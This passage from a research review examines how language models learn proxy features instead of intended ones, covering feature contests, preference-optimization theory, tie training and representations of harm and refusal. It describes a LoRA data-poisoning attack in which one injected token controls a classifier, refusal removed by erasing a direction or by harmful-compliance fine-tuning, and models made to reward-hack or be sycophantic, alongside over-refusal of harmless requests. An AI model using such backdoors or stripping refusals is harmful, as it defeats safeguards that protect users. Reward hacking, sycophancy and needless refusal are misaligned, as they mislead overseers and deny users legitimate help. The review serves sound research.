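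Neither the count nor the share of counterexamples gives a universal threshold. About 240 counterexamples were too few in Waterbirds, while 50 were enough for SafeStyle. The count helps compare different mixtures of the same data, but the number needed still depends on how hard the intended feature is to use.

In a further experiment, the author trained on three of the four kinds of passage and tested on the fourth. For refusals, this would mean adding balloon questions to the dataset and then testing the model on the email question, whose answer the dataset would not determine.

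Across the 663 pairs, adding the third kind of passage moved nearly every model towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. This was enough for the models to get the fourth kind right in 69% of cases. Adding it failed systematically when the proxy was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. It had almost no effect when the proxy transformed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

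So one-sided counterexamples are often enough, although the logic of the grid doesn't guarantee it. They are least reliable when the intended feature is weak and the proxy is strong, which is when they matter most for safety training.

### Where the ratings fail

Which feature wins a contest sometimes depends on how the two features' values are paired, which a single number per feature cannot explain. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The contest between sycophancy and hedging also reversed when the pairing changed. The reversals usually involved features whose effects on the activations overlapped, but many overlapping features showed no reversal, and the author found no rule for when reversals happen.

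Results were unstable when two features had similar ratings. In about 40% of training runs on such pairs, the model gave the same letter to almost every passage and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. The ratings therefore predict little unless the gap between two features is large.

The tests with six features at once raise a more serious problem for applying the results to real datasets. Probes and fine-tuned models agreed less in these tests, and the two-feature ranking did not carry over in any simple way. Preference data contain dozens of correlated features, most of which predict the label only weakly, while each feature in the contests predicted it 100% of the time. The contests measure which feature wins when both are equally predictive, and provide little evidence about how much more predictive a weaker feature would have to be to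 win.

The passages are also synthetic, and a language model wrote nearly all of them. The author considers this the largest risk, and looked through some passages but did not check them extensively. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author estimates an 80% chance that the overall story is right, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The broad ranking has the best support, since it recurred across models and training methods. The reversals and the 12.7-nat threshold have much less support.

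### Varying the share of spurious data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods when either 10% or 90% of the training data contained a proxy. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, training 162 models in all.

The three methods were SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO does not need preference pairs because each training response has its own label, good or bad. Training raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. A response's influence levels off as its probability moves further from a reference point. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses against such a point.

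The datasets covered three tasks: school mathematics problems, questions about a passage of text, and instructions with exact constraints, such as a word that must end every sentence. Some proxies were extra material in the correct response, such as an irrelevant date. Others made the data unusually narrow, for example by limiting correct mathematics answers to the range from 1 to 5. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models as the proxy's share rose from 10% to 90%. It leaves out two instruction tasks on which nearly every model scored close to zero.

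| Task and proxy | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Passage questions: certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passage questions: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage questions: answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
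| Passage questions: "no answer" always correct | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task. They found DPO and KTO more robust in mathematics and SFT better on questions about a passage. But most of these differences were already there at 10%, so they mainly reflect how well each method suits each task. In mathematics, SFT was more than 20 points behind at 10%, and the gap was smaller at 90%.

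The training settings also favoured stability in DPO and KTO. SFT ran for three passes through the data with a learning rate four to seven times higher, while the others ran for one pass. DPO's accuracy stayed between 28% and 31% on all the passage questions, whatever the proxy. DPO may resist shortcuts, or training may have hardly changed the model. Comparing each trained model with its starting model would help to tell these explanations apart.

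Accuracy doesn't measure reliance on several of these proxies. A model that has learned to put an unnecessary date in its answers can still answer correctly. The same is true of the mathematics proxy, which consisted of words like "the" and "in". The missing test would pair a wrong answer that has the date with a right answer that lacks it, and check which one the model prefers.

The largest drop came from the dataset in which the preferred response was always "no answer". With 90% of that data, SFT models scored 10.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worst at 7.0%. These models learned what the responses taught them, so the drop reflects bad labels more than a shortcut, and using a larger model does not protect against it. SFT trains a model to copy every preferred response in full, so it may be the method most exposed to this kind of error.

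In the feature contests, models trained with SFT and DPO followed the same feature. The Llama results do not contradict this, because they measure lost accuracy, not which feature a model follows. Neither study supports switching to a particular training method as a general remedy for shortcuts.

### One injected token

Mechanical marks did better in the feature contests than their effect on activations suggested, and an extreme case comes from work on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how many independent directions it can change the weights in. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a single token into the training texts of only one class, so that the token was correlated with that label. Mateos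 Salles (2026) describes the results in more detail in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that extends this work.

In one experiment, the token was part of a date and appeared at a random place in every training text of its class. The researchers then put it into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No injected token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
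| Token in class 0 texts | 24,686 | 314 |
| Token in class 1 texts | 512 | 24,488 |

The date token decided the classifier's answer about 98% of the time, although the content of the texts also predicted the label. By the logic of the contests, the token was a much stronger feature than the content. Anyone who knew the token could control the classifier's decision.

Mateos Salles then varied the rank of the addition and the amount of injected text. When one token was injected per text, a higher rank increased reliance on it, particularly when at least half of the texts contained it. When injected tokens made up 10% of a text's tokens, a higher rank often reduced the reliance. In a 22-million-parameter model on film reviews, the gap in accuracy between test texts with and without the tokens fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

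The proposed explanation is that a token's effect needs only one direction of change, while the meaning of a text needs several. Extra directions only strengthen the shortcut when the token alone can fit the training data, but otherwise they let the model learn some of the meaning too. Mateos Salles does not present this as a proof, and the pattern is not uniform. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice question set, a 3-billion-parameter model had a gap of 4.6 points at rank 1 and 8.8 at rank 64.

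Larger models had much smaller gaps on film reviews, about 1 point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The gap cannot exceed the share of clean texts that the model gets wrong, so a model that classifies film reviews almost perfectly will have a small gap even if adding the token could flip its predictions. Putting the token for the opposite class into each text, as in the experiment with the 25,000 texts, tests robustness properly.

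Cleaning the data did not reliably help. Mateos Salles tried paraphrasing the injected texts with language models and running grammar-correction tools, but enough of the tokens survived to manipulate the fine-tuned models. *LoRA Users Beware* concludes that no existing checker or preprocessor can sanitise such a dataset.

The injected tokens are artificial, and Mateos Salles found that single tokens in the clean datasets rarely revealed much about the class. Safety datasets may naturally contain more revealing tokens. In VLGuard, for example, the opening word "share" appeared only in harmful questions.

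## Why more preference data can leave a proxy in place

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that collecting more preference pairs from the same source will not stop a model from rewarding proxies such as length or flattery. In their simplified model of preference training, a proxy's weight depends on averages over the data, and collecting more data does not change those averages. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs whose two responses are equally good.

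### The simplified model

Suppose that a list of numbers φ(x, y) describes each response y to a prompt x, with one number for each feature, such as accuracy, length or politeness. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to

e^(θ·φ(x, y))

where θ holds a weight for each feature, and θ·φ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Training can change only the weights. Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences depend only on the intended features, so an ideal policy would give every proxy a weight of zero.

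For such a policy, DPO's loss on a preference pair depends only on Δφ, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β θ̃·Δφ

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), θ̃ is how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The margin m is positive when training has pushed the policy towards the preferred response. With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is the loss for a reward model, so the analysis also applies to reward models.

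No simple formula gives the weights that minimise this loss. Moya and colleagues therefore replace σ(m) with the straight line ½ + m/4, which is accurate for small margins. The average slope of the loss is then

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃

where μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is a table of the average products of every two feature differences, including each difference with itself. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

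Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ

A larger sample from the same source lets us estimate μ and Σ more precisely, but it doesn't change their true values or the weights that training converges toward.

The approximation replaces the loss with (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so training pushes the margin on every pair toward 2. A feature gains weight if it helps do this, whether or not it is related to quality.

### A worked example

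This example uses an invented dataset with one intended feature, quality, and one proxy, and sets β = 1. The preferred response is better by 0.2 in half of the pairs and by 1.8 in the other half. In 90% of pairs, only the preferred response has the proxy, so the proxy difference is +1. In the other 10%, only the rejected response has it, so the difference is −1. The size of the quality gap does not depend on the proxy.

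The average quality lead is 1.0 and the average proxy difference is 0.8. The average squares are 1.64 and 1, and the average product is 0.8. If a is the weight on quality and b the weight on the proxy, the equations are

1.64a + 0.8b = 2
0.8a + b = 1.6

and the solution is a = 0.72 and b = 1.02. The proxy gets more weight than quality, although the labels contain no mistakes and a policy that used only quality would rank every pair correctly.

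The table gives these weights and three variations. The last two columns show the margin on pairs in which the worse response has the proxy. A negative margin means the model picks the worse response. The rows with ties include pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the proxy, as explained later in this section.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on proxy | Margin, small quality lead | Margin, large quality lead |
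|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the better response in 90% of pairs | 0.72 | 1.02 | −0.88 | +0.27 |
| Same, with ties as 30% of the data | 0.93 | 0.60 | −0.42 | +1.07 |
| Proxy with the better response in every pair | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Same, with ties as 30% of the data | 0.64 | 0.95 | −0.83 | +0.20 |

In the 90% case, the model misjudges only the pairs where the quality lead is small and the proxy favors the worse response. Those make up 5% of the data, so it would score 95% on held-out pairs from the same source. If the proxy later favored the worse response in 90% of pairs, accuracy would fall to 55% and the average margin would fall from 1.54 to −0.10. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, to a first approximation, if the intended features behave as before, the change in performance equals β/2 times the proxy's weight times the change in its average difference.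 Performance therefore doesn't drop if the proxy keeps its old correlation after training.

When the proxy accompanies every better response, quality gets no weight. The proxy alone brings every margin to exactly the target of 2, and because quality varies between pairs, giving it any weight would move margins away from it.

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a proxy gains weight. Mean bias occurs when the preferred responses have more of the proxy on average than the rejected ones. Correlation leakage occurs when the difference in the proxy between the two responses correlates with the difference in an intended feature, so both receive weight. Their theorem states that if either is present, the proxy's weight will be nonzero except in special cases where the effects cancel exactly.

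With one intended feature, one proxy and β = 1, the proxy's weight is

b = 2(Cμₚ − Xμ_q) / (CS − X²)

where μ_q and μₚ are the average differences in quality and in the proxy, C and S are their average squares, and X is their average product. In the 90% example, the part that depends on μₚ contributes +2.62, and the part that depends on μ_q contributes −1.60, so leakage reduces the proxy's weight there.

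Leakage alone can also give the proxy a weight. Suppose that in half the pairs the better response leads in quality by 1.8 and has the proxy, and in the other half it leads by 0.2 and the worse response has the proxy. The proxy is then equally common among preferred and rejected responses, but the solution gives quality a weight of 2 and penalises the proxy with a weight of −1.6, which brings both margins to 2. Balancing a dataset so that longer and shorter responses win equally often, as Singhal and colleagues did, removes the mean bias in length but not necessarily the leakage.

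### How far the theorem reaches

The straight line approximates σ(m) well only when margins are small. Its error is below 0.02 at a margin of 1, but at a margin of 2 it gives 1.0 instead of 0.88. The error hardly matters for a weak skew, like the one towards longer answers in WebGPT. If length is the only feature, its weight is 0.228 under the approximation and 0.229 exactly. For a proxy that wins 90% of the time, the approximate weight is 1.6 and the exact weight is 2.2.

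The margins in the worked example reach 2.3, so the approximation is poor there too. In their simulations, Moya and colleagues corrected for larger margins by multiplying every weight by the same factor. This restored agreement with the measured size of the proxy weights, but it cannot change which pairs a model ranks incorrectly, because that depends on the ratio between the weights.

The full loss can change that ratio because it has no target of 2 and keeps falling as the margins grow. In the 90% example, quality alone ranks every pair correctly, so training can keep lowering the loss by raising the weight on quality. A larger proxy weight increases the loss on the exceptions, so the proxy's weight settles near 1.1. With enough training, the weight on quality would pass about 5.5, at which point the model would rank every pair correctly and the proxy would no longer affect any decision.

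When the data contain no exceptions, both weights grow together, and the proxy's weight approaches five times that of quality. The model then misjudges every pair in which the proxy is reversed, however long training continues. This agrees with the third condition of the shortcut account, that counterexamples are rare or absent. It also shows that unlimited training is not the same as unlimited data, which is all the theorem covers. Real training stops early, and its first steps favour the proxy more than its last ones would, because each weight initially moves in proportion to its average difference, which is 1.0 for quality and 0.8 for the proxy.

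Noisy labels can also remove the proxy. Suppose raters care only about quality but sometimes choose the worse response, with the probabilities in the usual reward-model formula. With unlimited data, the full loss is lowest at the raters' weights, which give the proxy zero weight. In the small-margin approximation, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. Under the theorem, such cancellation is a rare exception, but raters of this kind are the standard assumption behind reward models.

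The paper's simulations are consistent with this but do not settle it. In one, the simulated raters followed only the intended features, and the proxy weights rose and then drifted down over 15,000 training steps, ending above the predicted value. In another with such raters, accuracy on data with a reversed proxy stayed just below chance even with 50,000 pairs. That simulation limited the overall size of the weights, which favours spreading weight over every feature that correlates with quality. In a third, the raters gave weight to the proxies, so the labels rewarded the proxies.

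More realistically, a proxy can survive because the model cannot measure quality exactly. If the proxy adds information about which response is better, even a perfectly trained model will use it, and more data will not change that.

### More pairs in a small network

The approximation does not strictly apply to neural networks, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears there. They gave each artificial response a hidden quality score and used it to generate ten intended features and several proxies. They then passed all the features through a fixed random network, so that the resulting inputs did not show which features were intended and which were proxies. They trained a small network on these inputs with the same kind of loss.

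Accuracy on test pairs with the proxies reversed stayed near 25%, compared with 50% for guessing, as the number of training pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000.

This is strong evidence that more data from one source need not remove a proxy, but the design strongly favored the proxy. According to the published settings, one proxy was apparently six times the quality score with very little noise, while each intended feature had noise about as large as the variation in quality. The proxy therefore predicted quality in training better than the intended features did. In the terms of the shortcut account, it had higher predictivity and probably higher availability. The experiment doesn't show that a proxy would remain after 128,000 pairs if the intended feature were more reliable.

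### The hotel experiment

A second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with 1 billion parameters. Each prompt described a traveller and two hotels, and the model had to choose the better one. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the right answer. The proxies were seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees.

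In training, the proxies followed the hotel's true value almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs, then tested it on 2,000 pairs with the same correlation, 2,000 with no correlation, and 2,000 with the correlation reversed. They also trained versions on data that was 30% ties, meaning pairs of hotels with nearly equal value. In informative ties, one hotel had the best possible proxy details and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, the proxy details followed the small difference in value, as in ordinary pairs.

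| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model trained on ordinary pairs relied on the proxies, but much less than the small network did. It was still right 64% of the time when every proxy pointed the wrong way, so price, distance and star rating must have influenced its choices considerably. A pretrained language model probably already treats these as stronger reasons to choose a hotel than the size of its lobby. That would fit the second condition, availability, but Moya and colleagues did not test the model before fine-tuning or measure how easily it could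 use each detail.

Informative ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by more than 22 points without lowering it on ordinary ones. The model still used the proxies, because otherwise its accuracy would have been about the same on all three tests. In a separate sweep with five random seeds, the first ties helped most. Accuracy on reversed pairs rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data (about 560 ties), and by another 11 when they made up half.

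### Why ties reduce a proxy's weight

In tie training, a developer collects pairs of equally good responses, randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred, and adds the pairs to the ordinary data without changing the loss. This does more than add noise because the loss responds unequally to the two labels.

Suppose the model favours the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2. If the label agrees, the slope of the loss is only 0.12, because the model already expects that answer to win. If the label disagrees, the slope is 0.88. Averaged over both labels, training reduces the margin with a force of

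½ tanh(m/2)

which is 0.38 at a margin of 2 and zero at a margin of zero. The equally good responses do not differ in quality, so the only way to shrink the margin is to reduce the weight on length or on whatever else differs between them.

In the equations, ties leave the average difference in quality unchanged apart from dilution, and they add to the average square of the proxy difference. If a fraction α of the data are ordinary pairs, and the proxies vary independently and equally in each kind of data, the proxy weights shrink at least by the factor

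αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

where λ and s² are the average squares of a proxy difference in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. With α = 0.7 and ties that vary five times as much as ordinary pairs on this measure, the factor is about a third. In simulations with the log-linear model, the measured reductions matched the formula.

In the worked example, making ties 30% of the data lowered the proxy's weight from 1.02 to 0.60 but changed no decisions. The model still misjudged pairs in which the better response had only a small lead in quality and the proxy pointed to the worse one. Under the approximation, correcting those pairs would take more than about 69% ties. If the tied responses differed twice as much on the proxy, about 36% would be enough, which is why the informative ties about hotels used extreme values. But when the proxy accompanied every better response, the ties gave quality a positive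 weight where it previously had none.

Enough one-sided counterexamples, like the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added, can push a proxy's weight below zero, whereas balanced ties push it towards zero but not past it, whether it starts positive or negative.

A developer also does not have to name every proxy, since ties reduce the weight of any feature that varies between the tied responses. This is an advantage over the length penalty and PRISM's list of attributes, but the experiments give it little support so far, because the researchers chose which details varied in the hotel ties. Moya and colleagues suggest pairing responses from different prompts when the proxies are unknown, but they did not test this on a language model.

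Ties can also miss a proxy that is the same in both responses. If longer answers are usually more confident, ties that vary length but keep confidence fixed could move weight from length to confidence, much as the length penalty may have done in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The proof for several proxies assumes that the ties do not strengthen the remaining pull towards the proxies.

### Choosing which ties to train on

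Some ties are more useful than others, because a tie between responses that the model already scores equally has no effect on its weights. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study how to pick the most useful ones from a large pool. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone, then estimate how much each tie would reduce its reliance on proxies. For a log-linear policy, this influence is

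A = (β / 2N) · tanh(m/2) · a

where N is the number of ordinary pairs, m is the first model's margin on the tie, and a measures whether the tie would push the weights in a helpful direction after the other weights adjust. The value of a can have the opposite sign to m, so some ties increase reliance on proxies.

Calculating a requires knowledge of the proxies and of how the loss curves around the solution, which is expensive to obtain for a large model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore also rank ties by the absolute size of m alone, which only requires running the model on each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a bell-shaped distribution like that of the ordinary pairs, the expected influence is proportional to

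m · tanh(m/2)

so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

In log-linear simulations, 100 ties selected by margin gave the same accuracy on reversed data as about 300 random ties. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed pairs, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

Another of their tasks is closer to safety training. They took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset, in which the safer response always won, and inserted emojis so that it usually had more of them. The intended feature was safety and the proxy was the number of emojis. They made ties by pairing the safer response with a copy that had its emojis removed. After training with 500 selected ties, the model picked the safer response in 68.4% of reversed pairs, against 59.3% with random ties. Ties reduced the problem but did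 not solve it, even though the researchers knew the proxy and could remove it exactly.

Selecting pairs by margin has a risk that these experiments could not reveal, because they used constructed ties in which the two responses were about equally good. In natural data, when a judge calls a pair a tie but the model scores the two responses very differently, the judge may be wrong and the model right. Choosing the pairs with the largest margins would then concentrate the judge's mistakes in the training data, and the balanced labels would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

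### Who decides that two answers are equally good

One objection to tie training is that someone has to know the true value of each response. A developer with a reliable judge of quality could use it to label ordinary pairs, and if the developer has no such judge, the ties may be wrong too.

Moya and colleagues reply that tied responses need not be exactly equal in quality, as long as they differ much less in quality than in the proxies. The hotel ties were near-ties, with values that differed by less than a set threshold. In a simulation where the tied responses varied slightly in quality and much more in the proxies, tie training still reduced the proxy weights and moved the weights on the intended features closer to what they would have been without proxies. Moya and colleagues concede that true value is hard to verify in practice, and leave open how large a mismatch the method can tolerate.

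Random errors in judging ties are therefore not a serious problem, but systematic ones are. Suppose the judge's score is quality plus a small bonus for length. When the judge calls two answers equal, the longer one is worse by the amount of its extra bonus. Training the model to score them equally then makes it trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge.

Tie training can still improve the model if the judge of ties is less biased than the source of the ordinary labels. A developer might collect most of its data from users' quick ratings and pay experts to find a smaller number of ties. The model would then move towards the experts' judgement, but ties alone could not move it past that. This approach is promising for length, since a careful reader can often tell that two answers have the same content. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, because the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues'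 study hardly agreed on which responses were better.

Ties are also limited to features of the response. Both responses in a preference pair share the same prompt, so an alarming word in the prompt is present for both. To stop a model from refusing the balloon question, a developer needs a pair in which answering is preferred to refusing, which is a counterexample rather than a tie.

### Consistency training

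Consistency training addresses features of the prompt more directly. It trains a model to give the same answer, or to have similar internal activations, when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, a developer samples the model's answer to a clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give that answer when the prompt includes a misleading cue. For example, the clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and the other version might add that the user thinks it is 14.

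Consistency training needs no human labels, because the model's own answers serve as the targets. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, training spreads the mistake to other versions of the prompt. Tie training, by contrast, requires someone other than the model to judge that two responses are equally good.

A model that has learned to refuse only when a request contains an alarming word refuses to explain how to blow up a house, but may answer the same request in milder language. If the developer treats the mild version as the clean prompt, consistency training teaches the model to answer both. If the alarming version is the clean prompt, the model would learn to refuse both. That is the right result for this request, but the same choice would teach the model to refuse harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon, even in milder language.

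Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each first fine-tuned to have one of four faults. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice causes broader misbehaviour. With every method, it made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

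The sycophantic models had learned a shortcut. In their training data, users always proposed the correct answer to a divisor problem and the model always confirmed it, so both "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fitted the data. The test was whether the model would also confirm a wrong answer. Consistency training added no examples in which a user was wrong and a person had written the correct reply, so it was not guaranteed to favour checking over agreeing.

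Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken faults that vary from one sample or phrasing to another and to strengthen those that are stable. They prove this for methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. Their further experiments indicate that selection is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the reduction in the unstable faults. Selecting or revising answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

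The fourth fault was an ordinary shortcut in classifying restaurant reviews. Mentions of "ambiance" correlated with particular ratings in the training data, and the test data reversed that correlation. Consistency training had almost no overall effect on this fault. The models were deliberately made faulty and the largest ones had only one training run each, so the size of these effects in a normally trained model is uncertain.

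## Evidence that models can learn the concept of harm

All the remedies so far assume that a model will rely on a proxy for harm unless the training data weakens that proxy. This may not be true of a language model that already learned a concept of harm in pretraining. Fine-tuning can then attach refusal to that concept instead of building a detector from a few hundred examples, and the model will answer the balloon question and refuse the email question even though the training data determined neither answer. The feature contests gave a hint of this, since harmfulness became more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model.

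For this to work, the model has to represent harm and use that representation when deciding whether to refuse. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these requirements.

### Harm and refusal inside chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of a model's internal activations. Erasing it removes much of the model's ability to refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Other researchers often assumed that this direction was the model's representation of harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the single-direction account groups many kinds of safety violation into one class.

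*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* disputes that assumption, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the template text that follows it, just before the model answers. At each point they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused (μ_H) and of harmless requests that it had answered (μ_S). They then scored other requests by

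s = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_S)

where h is the request's activation and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones.

When a model behaves correctly, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so only its mistakes can show whether the score tracks harm or refusal. At the end of the request, the score tracked harm. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored like the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse scored like the harmless ones it answered. At the end of the template, the score instead tracked whether the model was about to refuse or answer. So when a model wrongly refused questions from XSTest, those questions had on average scored like harmless ones a few tokens earlier.

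The researchers then added each direction to the activations of harmless requests. At the best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of the time with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To tell the two effects apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", so the model judged harmless requests to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

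This is good evidence that the model has the concept and can use it when asked about harm. The evidence that the concept determines refusals is mixed. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and the wrongly refused questions were refused even though they were represented as harmless. Retraining the last layer showed something similar in the Waterbirds network, which encoded the bird but relied on the background. All three chat models had already had safety training, so the experiment cannot show that they learned the concept in pretraining.

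The representation also has gaps. The researchers computed the two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, used the score as a detector, and tested it on each model's mistakes.

| Requests the detector classified correctly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
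| Harmful and persuasively reworded, and the model answered | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered looked harmless by this measure. A better link between harm and refusal would not have prevented those answers, because the models had not recognised the harm.

In another result that supports the shortcut explanation, fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests made it comply with new ones, but its harm score for them hardly changed. Fine-tuning can therefore change when a model refuses without changing what it recognises as harmful, which is all the shortcut explanation requires.

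### What safety fine-tuning adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked at the change that safety fine-tuning makes, where most other work looks at the finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests in several known disguises, balanced with harmless requests from OR-Bench. They then found the linear map that best turns the activations before training, x, into the activations after it:

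x_after ≈ Wx + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. They broke W − I into separate directions and ranked them by how far training had moved the activations along each.

The largest direction predicted refusals well in the later layers and responded to harmful subjects, such as divisive ideologies. Several smaller ones responded to wording typical of disguised requests, such as a hypothetical setting. Removing one of these smaller directions made the model stop refusing one style of disguised request but not the others. Pan and colleagues, citing Geirhos and colleagues, suggest that safety training may pick up spurious correlations.

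Here the model clearly uses the wording, probably because the disguises came with harmful requests in the training data. But the model had already had ordinary safety training, so recognising disguises was probably most of what it had left to learn. The result may therefore exaggerate how much wording matters when a developer teaches refusal from scratch. Pan and colleagues expect, but did not test, that a model already recognises toxic content after pretraining. If so, their method would not detect that ability, because training would not need to change it.

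The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refuse some harmful requests before any chat training, though less often than the chat versions, which refused 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat fine-tuning strengthened the existing refusal mechanism, and a vector taken from the chat model could switch refusal on or off in the base model. In the older LLaMA 1 7B, fine-tuning seems to have added different mechanisms. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, so it cannot include ChatGPT's answers.

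That contrast partly supports the objection to the shortcut account. Fine-tuning a recent model does seem to build on something learned in pretraining, but that may be an imitation of earlier chatbots' refusals, which would include whatever proxies those chatbots relied on.

### How the training method changes refusal

Nguyen and colleagues also examined the internals of the models they had trained with and without written reasoning. They trained a third version of each with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from preference pairs but, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

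In all three model families, the refusal directions after plain SFT and after ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but after SFT with reasoning it grew gradually stronger through the network. Writing out reasons evidently gave these models a different way to refuse.

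Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find out which layers affect refusal. This method copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures the change in refusal. Patching the first layer had an effect in eight of the nine trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm.

That inference is weak. The first layer has had little chance to combine words, so an effect there fits a response to single alarming words at least as well. The prompts also paired harmful requests with harmless ones without holding the vocabulary fixed, so harm and its usual words changed together. Patching between the question about the house and the question about the balloon would separate harm from vocabulary. The work shows that the training method changes how a model computes a refusal, but not whether any of the nine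 models computes it from harm.

### Carry-over to new kinds of harm

A model that has learned to refuse based on the concept of harm should refuse to help with fraud even if its refusal examples covered only violence and theft. There is no particular reason to expect this of a model that has only learned to detect features of those examples. Researchers can test the difference directly by leaving a whole kind of harm out of the refusal data, then asking the model about it in both plain and innocent-sounding words. They should also ask the same questions before fine-tuning, because a base model already refuses some of them, and those refusals would otherwise be mistaken for generalization.

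Evidence from models' internal representations is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harm directions varied between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were much more alike. The similarity of the refusal directions should make it easy for refusal to generalize across categories once something triggers it, but because the harm directions differ, some categories might not trigger it.

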